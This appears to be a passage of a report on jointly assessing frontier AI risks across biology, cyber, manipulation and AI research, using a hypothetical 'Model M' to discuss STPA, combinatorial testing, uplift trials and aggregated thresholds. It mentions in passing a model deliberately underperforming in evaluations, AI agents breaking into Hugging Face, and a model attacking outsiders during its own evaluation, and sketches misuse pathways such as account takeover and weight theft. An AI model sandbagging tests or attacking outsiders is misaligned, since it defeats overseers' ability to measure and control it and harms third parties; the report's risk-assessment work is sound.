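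Results in different domains can also depend on the same untested assumption. M's three below-threshold results all depend on the assumption that M did its best in the tests, so they are not independent evidence of safety.

The last kind of dependence is a mitigation in one domain that raises the risk in another. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on local ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars off on arrival. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Mars Polar Lander's early sampling was a similar mitigation. It limited the load on the processor but exposed the software to the false touchdown signal.

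M's looser filter helps real laboratories, but it also gives thieves a reason to steal approved accounts. Making the standard filter stricter could increase this risk, because more laboratories would apply for the looser one, the vetting staff would have less time for each application, and there would be more approved accounts to attack. The biology team would record only an improvement, because its tests would show the standard filter blocking more.

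### Trials on AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin program, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. They based the sepsis analysis mainly on a published paper.

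They concluded that the four steps carry over to AI but need adapting. One difficulty is that an AI system's place in the diagram can change. A sepsis alert is information if doctors may ignore it, but a command if the hospital requires them to follow it. Rismani and colleagues also found a recurring kind of loss scenario that they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. For M, an update that improves only its programming ability could invalidate the account reviewers' assumption about strangers without prompting anyone to reopen the biology verdict.

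Their sepsis example resembles M's biology report. An audit of the alert model alone could find acceptable accuracy, yet a baby could still die because a doctor misread an alert or trusted it too much. Only an assessment of the data, the model and the doctor together could reveal that hazard.

The trial by Mylius comes closer to frontier models. He applied STPA to a published outline of a safety case for an AI agent working inside an AI company, and identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the outline had not made explicit. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so a full version might have included them. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

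Both trials show that people can apply the method to AI systems and that it produces specific, checkable scenarios. Neither was designed to study how one risk domain depends on another, and neither included a second team analysing the same system with a different method.

As an example of the effort required, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, analysing the reliability of a service. They reported that the same analysis done at the start would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but they made this judgment in hindsight, and one of the handbook's two authors also co-wrote the Google report. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labour-intensive and treats this, rather than its value, as what limits wider use.

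### Comparisons with older methods

The usual alternatives to STPA are fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster, and failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace what would follow. A 2018 slide presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, sorts the methods by what they can find. Failure modes analysis finds failures that do no harm, STPA finds harm that occurs without a failure, and both STPA and the older methods apply where a failure causes harm.

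For M, failure modes analysis would work well enough on the filter, which fails whenever it lets a dangerous answer through. It would work badly on the vetting staff, because they follow their procedure exactly when they approve the impostor.

A fault tree is a stronger alternative to STPA than the slides suggest, because it can include a branch that crosses two domains. For example, the top of the tree could be "a stranger gets the blocked help", and a branch below it could require that the stranger both tricks an employee and passes the login checks. But somebody has to think of the branch first, and even that may not be enough. The specialists who drew the lander's fault tree thought of the fatal signal, but the lander was still lost. Any advantage of STPA would have to come from prompts that lead analysts to combinations they would otherwise miss.

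Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases the system had already had an accident the analysts hadn't heard about, and only STPA found the cause. Such a test is persuasive in principle, because the right answer is known from the accident. However, Leveson and Thomas are two of the method's leading developers, and for some of the evidence their handbook refers readers to talks at MIT workshops on the method. A longer list of scenarios also isn't necessarily a better one. A fair comparison would give separate teams the same training, the same number of days and a system with known flaws, and count how many of the flaws each team found.

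### What STPA leaves undone

STPA doesn't produce probabilities. It can show that the biology report's 1% depends on an untested belief about paperwork, but not whether the true figure is 1.2% or 5%. Leveson and Thomas leave likelihood out on purpose. Software and people don't fail at random with known frequencies the way worn parts roughly do, and psychologists have found that people are bad at estimating the chances of unusual events. Leveson and Thomas also say that engineers on real projects have dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely even though STPA found plausible ways for them to happen.

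That is a good reason not to guess, but M's release committee still has to choose between scenarios. It is better placed to do so than the designers of an aircraft that doesn't exist yet, because M is finished and the company can measure how often its vetting staff accept applications that M wrote.

Analysts also can't tell from the method when they have done enough. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but that completeness covers only the commands on the diagram. If analysts leave the help desk that resets laboratories' passwords off the diagram, the table will have no row for it and they will write no scenario about it. Rismani and colleagues accept that their list of scenario types is not exhaustive. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version of the last step, meant to help beginners who get stuck and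 to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

The work also grows with the number of commands. M's table has four commands and 16 cells, and a company with 50 commands would have 200 cells, many of them needing several scenarios. Mylius suggests limiting the effort by picking one loss and pursuing only the unsafe actions that could lead to it, although analysts still need the whole control structure. For a joint assessment of M, mass deaths would be the obvious loss to pick.

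The result depends heavily on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts, or deliberately varied ones, and comparing their lists, because each analyst's values and assumptions affect what goes into the diagram. M's group should include the vetting staff and someone from every domain team, to avoid a gap like the one in the lander's code review, where the sensor engineer was missing.

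STPA diagrams relationships as control and feedback, and Rismani and colleagues note that this captures collaboration and social influence between agents poorly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were strangers leaving notes on a message board, and none was in charge of the others. The handbook lets an analyst draw the notes as a line between equals, but the four prompts apply to commands, and the analyst may not recognize a note from an equal as a command.

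Using AI for part of the analysis brings back the problem of shared dependence. Mylius expects that dividing the analysis into small, defined tasks will let language models do more of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* objects that analysts apply the method to systems such as aircraft and infusion pumps but never to the AI tool they are using, which is also relevant to safety. If M's company used M to search for ways around M's safeguards, a gap in M's abilities or a reluctance to reveal them would weaken the analysis.

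### Signs of a poor analysis

Because there is no score at the end, a reviewer has to judge an STPA by how the analysts wrote it. Leveson and Thomas list common mistakes, and several would be easy to spot in an analysis of M:

- The hazards use the word "unsafe", as in "M is used unsafely", and so never state which condition the company must prevent. A list much longer than about ten hazards is another warning, since it probably mixes in causes.
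- An unsafe action gives its result where the context should be. "Vetting staff approve an account, leading to an attack" provides nothing to check. "Vetting staff approve an account when the applicant is not a real laboratory" does.
- The context describes what someone believed and not what was true. The belief belongs in the loss scenario, as the explanation.
- Cells read "not applicable" without a reason, or because another safeguard would catch the problem.
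- The scenarios are lists of single causes, such as "stolen password", "slow review" and "weak filter".

For a joint assessment, a list of single causes is the worst of these because it turns STPA back into a search for one failure at a time and leaves out combinations. Someone reading "stolen password" and "slow review" on separate lines wouldn't learn that a thief with M's help could steal the password and also act in ways that keep the review slow.

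Other signs are specific to AI models. The diagram may connect each risk domain to the release committee but not to the other domains, in which case the analysts have copied the company's organisation chart. The scenarios may include no attacker who uses the model. The analysts may report a success rate for the biology safeguards without noting who attacked them or with what tools. If the analysts finish without asking the cyber or manipulation team any questions, they have probably looked only at biology.

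## Choosing and testing combinations

Joint assessment can involve so many combinations that a company could object that it would never end. Five risk domains make 10 pairs, or 26 combinations if groups of three, four and five are included (10 + 10 + 5 + 1). A sixth domain brings the total to 57, and accounting for different attackers, tools and targets multiplies it further. For cyber alone, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reached 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack.

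Nobody could test all of these, but people come to harm through pathways, and many combinations of domains don't form one.

### Cutting the list

Model M has four domains, which gives 11 combinations of two or more. The analysts can begin with the loss they most want to prevent, mass deaths from a biological weapon made with M's help. Every pathway to that loss involves biology or its safeguards, so they can drop the four combinations without biology. They would restore those four if the company added another loss, such as large-scale theft from banks.

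The analysts then ask what each domain contributes to the pathway, and drop any that contributes nothing. Someone who uses a program to reword a blocked question doesn't need a persuasive letter, for example, so manipulation drops out of that pathway. Four pathways remain:

| Pathway | What M contributes | Domains besides biology |
|---|---|---|
| False application | Letters and answers for the vetting staff | Manipulation |
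| Account takeover | Messages that deceive an employee, help with the login checks | Manipulation, cyber |
| Automated rewording | A program that tries thousands of versions | AI research |
| Theft of the weights | Scripts for the break-in, then code to strip out the safeguards | Cyber, AI research |

"Contributes nothing" has to mean that M's help can't change the chance of success, so a pass in that domain is not enough. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, don't measure AI's effect on steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time. This is sensible for one step, where the uplift can't exceed 1.18x, but analysts who skip three such steps in a pathway could miss a combined uplift of up to 1.63x.

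The lack of a test is a poor reason to drop a combination. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) does not evaluate language models combined with specialised biology software because no standardised benchmarks existed, though it acknowledges that such abilities could give attackers a qualitatively different level of help. A combination like that should stay on the list, marked as untested.

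Some combinations belong on the list even if no single plan uses both domains, because the verdicts for both rely on the same safeguard. Suppose M's cyber pass also relied on the account reviewers. An attacker could then keep the reviewers busy with a flood of cyber alerts, even from failed hacking attempts, while a second account asked about biology.

Murray and colleagues also prune scenarios by history and plausibility, favouring attacks that have happened before. They admit that this biases their choice towards familiar scenarios, but argue that novel ones probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That defence is weaker for combined pathways, which may be new because few people previously had all the necessary skills. A list drawn from past attacks would also have been little help in anticipating an AI model that attacks outsiders during its own evaluation, as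 happened twice in July 2026. An assessor can use history to decide which scenarios to test first, but it is a poor reason to drop any of them.

### How many conditions at once

Software testers face the same problem on a larger scale. A device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values has 10²⁰ possible settings. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions must coincide for a program to fail. For a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the answer is two.

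Kuhn and his colleagues examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from NIST, the American standards agency where Kuhn worked, a single condition triggered 67% of the NASA failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. No failure in the Mozilla browser or the Apache web server needed more than six conditions.

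Such a pattern reduces the number of tests needed, because one test can cover many combinations. In NIST's example, an application has to run on 72 platforms, which combine three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. Ten well-chosen tests cover every pair of options.

If routes to severe harm followed the same pattern, M's company could test pairs and a few larger groups and then stop. The finding probably does carry over to M's operating settings, such as account type, filter strictness, internet access and monitoring. These are discrete choices, much like NIST's platforms, and a company can cover every pair of them in a few runs.

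The approach carries over less well to abilities. Testers can't turn off M's fluency while they test its hacking, and a task that exercises one pathway doesn't cover several others at the same time. A takeover is also a sequence of events, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences. Mars Polar Lander had that kind of software, since the false signal did no damage until the touchdown logic was turned on.

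The studies also cover only failures that somebody managed to explain. The medical device figures come from 109 of 342 software recalls, because the other reports lacked the detail needed to count the conditions. Some of those failures may have gone unexplained because many conditions had to coincide. Most people who run into a software bug do so by accident, whereas an attacker will look for a rare combination and tell others about it.

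NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive", and its testing guide warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, still recommends going up to combinations of four to six and doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The results support testing small combinations before large ones, but not stopping at pairs. Two of M's four pathways, the takeover and the theft, involve three domains each, so a company that tested only pairs would miss both.

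### Designing a joint test

The easiest joint test is to multiply the results that the domain teams already have. This takes an afternoon, needs no new volunteers, and is good enough for ranking M's four pathways. However, a comparison in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the result can be badly wrong. Multiplying estimates of the chance of success at each phase of a ransomware attack gave 8.4% for the whole attack. But when AISI let Anthropic's Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network from start to finish, the model completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs.

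The two figures are about seven times apart, and Anterola and colleagues leave the gap as an open question. Part of it may arise because the estimates describe ransomware, while the simulation was a network takeover. The simulated success rate is also uncertain, since 6 successes in 10 runs give a 95% interval of about 26% to 88%. An earlier evaluation found 3 in 10, with an interval of 7% to 65%, which includes 8.4%. So multiplication may have understated the danger severalfold, or by much less.

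A more direct design is a single task in which the output of one domain feeds the next. For M's account takeover, the company could build a copy of its account system and have an actor play the laboratory employee. M helps a volunteer write to the employee. The volunteer then tries to log in using only what the actor gives away, and those who get in ask a harmless question that testers have set the filter to block. The company also runs each step on its own to compare the success rate of the whole chain with the product of the steps' success rates.

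This design catches effects that separate tests miss. For example, the employee's reply may reveal which login checks the laboratory uses, which makes the next step easier. Or a clumsy message may make the employee suspicious, so the reviewers are already watching when the stranger logs in. The drawbacks are that each test covers one pathway, an actor may be easier to fool than a real employee, and complete successes are rare.

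Testers can learn more from each attempt by recording how far it went, but measuring partial progress doesn't replace counting completions. In the figures Anterola and colleagues collect, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 of the 32 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6.

### Trials with people

A human uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and compares their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one of the most careful so far. Novices worked on five tasks over eight weeks in a secure laboratory in Massachusetts, half with language models and half with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups, of 10 and 47 people, on computer-based biology problems. Both studies covered only biology, so neither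 could show whether help in one domain adds to help in another.

A joint trial needs a combined arm, meaning a group that gets help on every step. The fullest version has four groups, here with the chances that M's invented figures predict for the whole takeover:

| Group | Help from M | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1% |
| 2 | With the deception only | 2% |
| 3 | With the login checks only | 2% |
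| 4 | With both | 4% |

The separate results would overstate the risk if the fourth group succeeded only 2% of the time, and understate it if that group succeeded 8% of the time. An assessor who only needs to know how dangerous M is can skip the second and third groups. Those groups help answer the more general question of whether the company can trust its separate tests next time.

To measure how far the combined result departs from the product of the separate uplifts, the company needs about four times as many people as a simple trial needs to measure one uplift with the same precision. It needs twice as many groups, with about twice as many people in each.

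In long trials, several problems make a model look less useful than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, points out that people in the group without AI can use it at home, that search engines now include it, and that participants who know each other may swap tips. The standard also asks for a clear statement of what a small study can and can't detect. The meaning of "uplift" varies too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND uses the term for any gain in human performance from AI, while the British institute looks at what bad actors could do with it. If two domain teams use different definitions, their numbers shouldn't be multiplied.

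*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol on volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. It argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes or no answer. A release committee with a 3x limit does need one, but description is still valuable in a joint trial because a success rate doesn't show whether the volunteers got stuck on the letter or on the login page.

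### Asking experts

Where an experiment would be dangerous or too slow, a company can ask experts instead. Murray and colleagues follow a protocol called IDEA, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them and revise them, and the organisers then combine the results. For each step of an attack, the experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. To connect their estimates to a real model, they suppose that the model can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty and no harder, then judge how likely an attacker using it would be to succeed.

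The work takes experts up to a month, part-time, for a single scenario. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used nine specialists for one scenario and language models acting as experts to produce estimates at scale. To test whether a human reviewer was paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one specialist, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors in a field he knew well, but less so about pathways that cross into other fields.

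The method helps with joint assessment because it keeps the estimates for different steps consistent. The same experts estimate every step of a scenario, and the calculation draws all its values from one expert at a time, so an expert's view of how skilled attackers are applies throughout. If different people estimate different steps, each may imagine a different attack, and the combined figure may describe none of them. M's company should therefore have a specialist in deception and a specialist in login security discuss the takeover together and each estimate every step.

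An assessor could multiply existing results to rank the pathways, build a chained task for each of the top few, and run a trial with people only for a pathway where the result could change the decision to release the model. Expert estimates can fill in the steps that nobody should rehearse, such as releasing a pathogen.

### Models tuned for one domain

All these designs depend on testers bringing out what the model can do, a process developers call elicitation. A team may prompt the model carefully, give it specialist tools, or train a copy further on problems in the team's domain. M's biology team might test a copy tuned on biology, while its cyber team tests a copy tuned on hacking and equipped with a full set of attack tools. Each result is then a fair estimate of M's best performance in one domain.

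No copy in these tests has both improvements. In Spera's three-capability example, this is like one copy having u1 and the other having u2, so that neither can reach f. Further training on one kind of problem can also make a model worse at others, so the biology copy may be worse at letters and code than the M that customers use. If the company ran the takeover task on that copy, the attempt might fail because of this weakness, which an attacker using M would not face.

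Multiplying the best results from two separately tuned copies can overstate the risk, because the attacker may not have access to either copy. An ordinary customer gets the released version, so testers should run the chained task on that. A thief with the weights could train several copies and pass the work between them, so the company should also let testers do this or tune one copy on both domains at once. A developer that already has both copies could measure how much the results differ with little extra work.

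### From success to harm

A success rate isn't yet a measure of risk. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm of a pathway as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all the pathways.

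The earlier estimate of M's residual risk already had this form. The formula also includes the number of attempts, which a threshold on ability leaves out. If news of M's usefulness doubled the number of attempts, the expected harm would double too, even though M's results on ability tests would stay the same.

Anterola and colleagues calculate P by multiplying the conditional chances of each stage, as in the earlier calculation for M's takeover. For cyber, they state that "cross-stage correlation is neglected" and that the stage chances don't vary with the attacker's skill. For biology, they set the chances by skill level and say that this accounts for the correlation that arises because a team that has managed one difficult laboratory stage is more likely to manage the next. They list whether skill levels do account for it among their unresolved questions.

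They also work through the domains one at a time. They measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. For AI research they give no harm figure, only a trigger for when a company's progress runs at five times its usual rate for at least three months, so there is no N, P or h to combine with the others. Manipulation has no section and counts only when it leads to a cyber loss. In the paper's illustrative figures, phishing and fraudulent business emails account for about $34 billion of the $68 billion a year that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add to cyber losses. The researchers chose most of those inputs themselves, so the total is not a forecast. M's takeover, which uses deceit and hacking to reach biology, would appear in none of the three calculations.

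Anterola and colleagues recognise a similar problem within cyber: credentials stolen in one attack can be used in another, but they treat the pathways as separate in their tables. They recommend that a mature version of their analysis use an attack tree, which weights the harm at each end point by its probability given everything that leads there. In such a tree for M, the account reviewers would appear once, so a weakness in their work would raise the risk on every branch that relies on them.

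### How much error the numbers carry

M's 4x uplift came from multiplying two 2x measurements as if they were exact. Real trials have sampling error, which analysts usually express on the logarithm of an uplift, because multiplying uplifts adds their logarithms.

Suppose each measurement has a standard error of 0.3 on that scale. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.11 to 1.28, which corresponds to an uplift of about 1.1x to 3.6x in each domain. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the two logarithms, 1.39. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, and the interval for the whole attempt is about 1.7x to 9.2x.

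The assessor can conclude that M makes the takeover more likely to succeed, since the whole interval is above 1x. They can't conclude that M exceeds the 3x limit, because values from 1.7x to 3x remain plausible, and they have even less basis for concluding that it is within the limit. If all uplifts seemed about equally likely beforehand (on the logarithmic scale), the chance that the true uplift is above 3x is about 75%. The domain passes are also less certain than they looked, since each interval extends above 3x.

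How a company treats uncertainty can decide the result. Anterola and colleagues suggest basing a future biology threshold on the 90th percentile of simulated uplift, a cautious estimate with only a one in ten chance of being too low. By that measure, M's uplift is 2.9x in each domain, still below both 3x thresholds. Its uplift for the pathway is 6.9x, so caution within each domain doesn't make up for leaving out the combination.

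The errors may not be independent. If both teams recruited bored volunteers, or if M held back in both tests, both results would be too low. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the interval for the product would widen to 1.2x–13x. Uncertainty also grows with the number of steps in a pathway, even when the errors are independent. After five steps, each with a standard error of 0.3, the result could be off by a factor of 3.7 in either direction.

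Testing the chain directly avoids the assumption of independence but needs more people. With the success rates in M's example, a standard error of 0.3 requires about 290 volunteers for the manipulation step and 120 for the cyber step, or 410 in total. Measuring the two steps as one chain, with the same error as the product of the separate estimates, would require about 670, because only 2% of unaided volunteers would complete both. Distinguishing 4x from 3x would require about eight times as many people in either design. AI agents can make that many attempts on a simulated network, but recruiting thousands of people to practise deceiving laboratory staff would be much harder.

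Published results are already close enough to a threshold for this uncertainty to matter. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's biology trials found an uplift of 1.82x for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97x for Claude Opus 4.5, against a threshold of 2x, but they give no intervals. If the standard error were also 0.3 there, the second figure could be anything from 1.1x to 3.5x, and an assessor who multiplied it by a cyber result would carry that uncertainty into the answer.

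## Reaching one overall verdict on a model

Model M's release committee has four domain verdicts, a list of pathways, and an estimate that M makes an attempt to take over a laboratory's account about four times more likely to succeed. The committee still has to decide whether to release M, and its decision depends partly on the rule it uses to combine these results.

### Combining the same results in different ways

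M's measured uplift is 2x in manipulation and 2x in cyber. The company accepts up to 3x in each domain and up to 3x for a whole attempt.

The simplest rule is to judge a model by its worst domain. M is at two-thirds of its limit in each domain, so it passes. OpenAI's 2023 tripwires worked roughly like this. The rule's advantage over taking an average is that a good result in one domain can't make up for a bad one in another. A model with an uplift of 5x in cyber and 1x in manipulation averages 3x, which would just be acceptable. But the worst-domain rule doesn't account for what two abilities can do together.

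The committee could instead add up the fraction of each limit that the model reaches. M then scores 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33 and fails because the total exceeds 1. Oddly, though, this sum counts an uplift of 1x, which means the model gives no help, as a third of a 3x limit.

Logarithms solve this, because uplifts that multiply have logarithms that add. If L is the limit for the whole pathway and u₁ and u₂ are the uplifts on its steps, then u₁ × u₂ is within L exactly when

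ln u₁ / ln L + ln u₂ / ln L ≤ 1

Giving no help now scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. M scores 0.63 + 0.63 = 1.26 and fails, because any score above 1 in the table is a failure.

| Uplift in manipulation and cyber | Uplift for the whole attempt | Worst domain | Plain sum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x and 2x | 4x | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| 1x and 2.5x | 2.5x | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
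| 1.5x and 1.5x | 2.25x | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Only the sum of logarithms gives the right answer in every row. The plain sum is too strict here, but with a higher limit it can be too lenient. If the company accepted up to 10x uplift, a model with 4x in each domain would pass on the plain sum, scoring 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, although its uplift for the whole attempt would be 16x. The sum of logarithms would be 1.20, so the model would fail.

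Even the logarithmic rule is exact only if the uplifts multiply. If the same people tend to be good at both steps, the rule may wrongly fail M. To check, the company has to set a separate threshold for the takeover and test the whole chain against it. Adding scores takes much less work than testing a chain, so it makes sense to add first and then test the chain only for pathways that score near or above 1.

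### Adding up chemicals

Regulators of toxic chemicals have faced this problem for decades, because people are rarely exposed to one chemical at a time. ATSDR's *Options and Issues for Assessing Health Impacts of Exposures to Multiple Chemicals* describes their usual tool, the hazard index. (ATSDR is the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry.) An assessor divides the exposure to each chemical, E, by the level that an agency considers safe, DL, and adds the results:

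HI = E₁/DL₁ + E₂/DL₂ + … + Eₙ/DLₙ

An index above 1 is a reason for concern. In ATSDR's example, someone takes in 0.9 units of a chemical whose safe level is 1 and 9 units of another whose safe level is 10, so the index is 0.9/1 + 9/10 = 1.8. An assessor would predict no harm if they assumed that the chemicals act independently and that the people most sensitive to one are the least sensitive to the other. According to *Methods Used or Proposed by Other Agencies*, the body that recommends American workplace exposure limits first discussed its procedure for mixtures in 1963 and has changed it little since. The procedure adds such fractions for substances that act on the same organ system, and allows exceptions where the main effects are independent.

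*Something from "nothing"* (Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp, 2002) tested eight chemicals that mimic the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, on yeast cells engineered to respond to it. The researchers mixed the chemicals in proportion to their potency so that none would dominate. Each was present below the highest concentration at which it had no observed effect, and below the concentration that produces 1% of the maximum effect. The mixture still had a substantial effect.

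Silva and her colleagues then compared ways of predicting that effect. Adding up the eight separate effects gave far too low a figure, as did assuming that the chemicals acted independently. Treating each chemical as a weaker or stronger version of the others, and adding the doses, predicted the result very well. A hypothetical example shows why adding effects can give too low a figure. Suppose the effect grows with the square of the dose and each chemical alone produces 0.5%. The eight effects add up to 4%, but eight times the dose produces 64 × 0.5%, or 32%.

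A no-effect level means only that a test detected no effect, not that the effect was zero, much as M's pass in cyber means only that its uplift was below 3x. But the yeast experiment supports adding doses only for chemicals that do the same thing. *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails*, a later review by Kortenkamp, concludes that dose addition predicts the combined effects of hormone-disrupting chemicals in the same category. Writing a letter and getting past a login check are different tasks, done one after the other, so we should add the logarithms of their uplifts instead of adding the uplifts like doses.

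Toxicologists also have a record of how often adding works. Across the studies ATSDR reviewed, departures from dose addition were generally smaller than fivefold. In an early study of 43 pairs of insecticides, 21 pairs fitted the prediction, 18 were less deadly to rats than expected and only 4 were deadlier. Nobody has a similar record for pairs of AI abilities, and such a record would probably be less reassuring, since an attacker can look for the pairs that work best together.

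A release committee could copy other parts of ATSDR's procedure. Assessors use data on the actual mixture if they have them, then data on a similar mixture, and add up components only when they have neither, which is usually the case. They can calculate a separate index for each organ, just as M's committee should calculate a separate sum for each pathway. When they have evidence of interactions, they score each pair of chemicals in both directions, because one chemical may make the other more toxic without the reverse being true. They multiply the direction of the effect (+1, 0 or −1) by weights for the quality of the evidence. For example, one combination gives 1 × 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.79, or about +0.40. ATSDR now considers the formula built on these scores useful mainly for showing whether a hazard is higher or lower than the index indicates.

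M's four domains would need 12 such scores. Cyber would score high for its effect on biology, because hacking gives access to approved accounts, and biology would score near zero for its effect on cyber.

Turning a hazard index into a binding limit has been harder. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) set an enforceable index of 1 for mixtures of certain PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water. EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions* (2026) proposed withdrawing it, and the court case over the rules is still open. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026), much of the September hearing concerned whether EPA had made its decisions in the right order, though the judges also heard argument about the index. The dispute is therefore poor evidence against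 adding risks together, but it shows that a combined limit also needs a sound procedure.

### When adding is wrong

Adding up the domains' fractions of their limits works badly for M because its biology pass depends on safeguards. In the earlier example, the residual risk was 0.02 disasters a year if attackers worked without M and 0.1 if they used it. Suppose the company had set a very generous limit of 0.04. The risk in the biology report would then be half the limit, but the true risk would be two and a half times the limit. M's cyber and manipulation skills make the biology fraction five times larger, and adding their own fractions to the reported half would not correct it. The committee has to correct the biology result before combining it with any others.

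Adding fractions also makes no sense if the limits protect against unrelated harms. Half of a limit on deaths plus half of a limit on financial losses adds up to one, but that total doesn't correspond to a limit on any harm. Most companies state their thresholds in words, so there is often no fraction to add.

The chances of separate harms do add up. Suppose a company limits the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year in each of four domains, and a model is just under the limit in all four. If no pathway crosses between domains, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 4 in 10,000 a year, but under the worst-domain rule the company would report just under 1 in 10,000. So a company needs an overall limit even if its domains never interact, and to apply one it has to estimate harm as well as ability.

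### Setting limits on harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses risk thresholds, which set how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The limit is the same whether the cause is one broken part or an interaction between several sound ones.

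A risk threshold therefore covers combined pathways as long as the risk estimate includes them. Koessler and colleagues at GovAI illustrate this with a diagram in which biological, cyber and persuasive abilities all feed into the same model of harm, through events such as theft of the AI model or acquisition of a weapon. Risk thresholds can also measure different kinds of risk in one unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't unknowingly accept far more danger in one domain than in another.

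The main difficulty is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Companies would also have an incentive to make their estimates low, and someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which a company defines risk thresholds, uses them to help set capability thresholds, and then bases its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

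This could bring M's problem back if the company sets each capability threshold separately. Suppose its risk threshold allows a 3x uplift for the takeover. A cyber threshold of 3x is right only if M gives no help with the deception. If the manipulation team measures a 2x uplift in deception, the cyber threshold for that pathway should fall to 1.5x. A company that follows this advice therefore needs to recalculate a domain's threshold whenever a result in another domain changes. Koessler and colleagues expect early risk models to cover only a few key scenarios, and a combined pathway would have to be among them.

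They also warn of the opposite error, that companies may set their thresholds too strictly if they ask only whether an ability could cause great harm and not how likely that harm is. The same problem arises with combined pathways, because analysts can always imagine one more chain of events, and a committee that blocked a release for each one would never release anything.

### The EU Code of Practice

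The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for the Code, but Meta refused to sign.

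Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk separately, they write scenarios, test the model, work out how harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity.

The test for release also covers a model's overall risk. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines measurable levels for each risk. It must describe how it will use them to decide whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that they are. The measure repeats the quoted phrase three times but gives no rule for combining the results, and the glossary doesn't define the term.

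The better reading of the words about overall risk is that a signatory has to explain why acceptable separate risks make the overall risk acceptable. A company could argue that this always follows, since signatories apply their criteria "to each identified systemic risk" and never have to estimate an overall probability. But the words about overall risk would then add nothing. The Act's similar test for a different class of systems, those it calls high-risk, requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues point out. A signatory's explanation need not include a number, but saying that every domain passed is not enough, because it only restates the premise.

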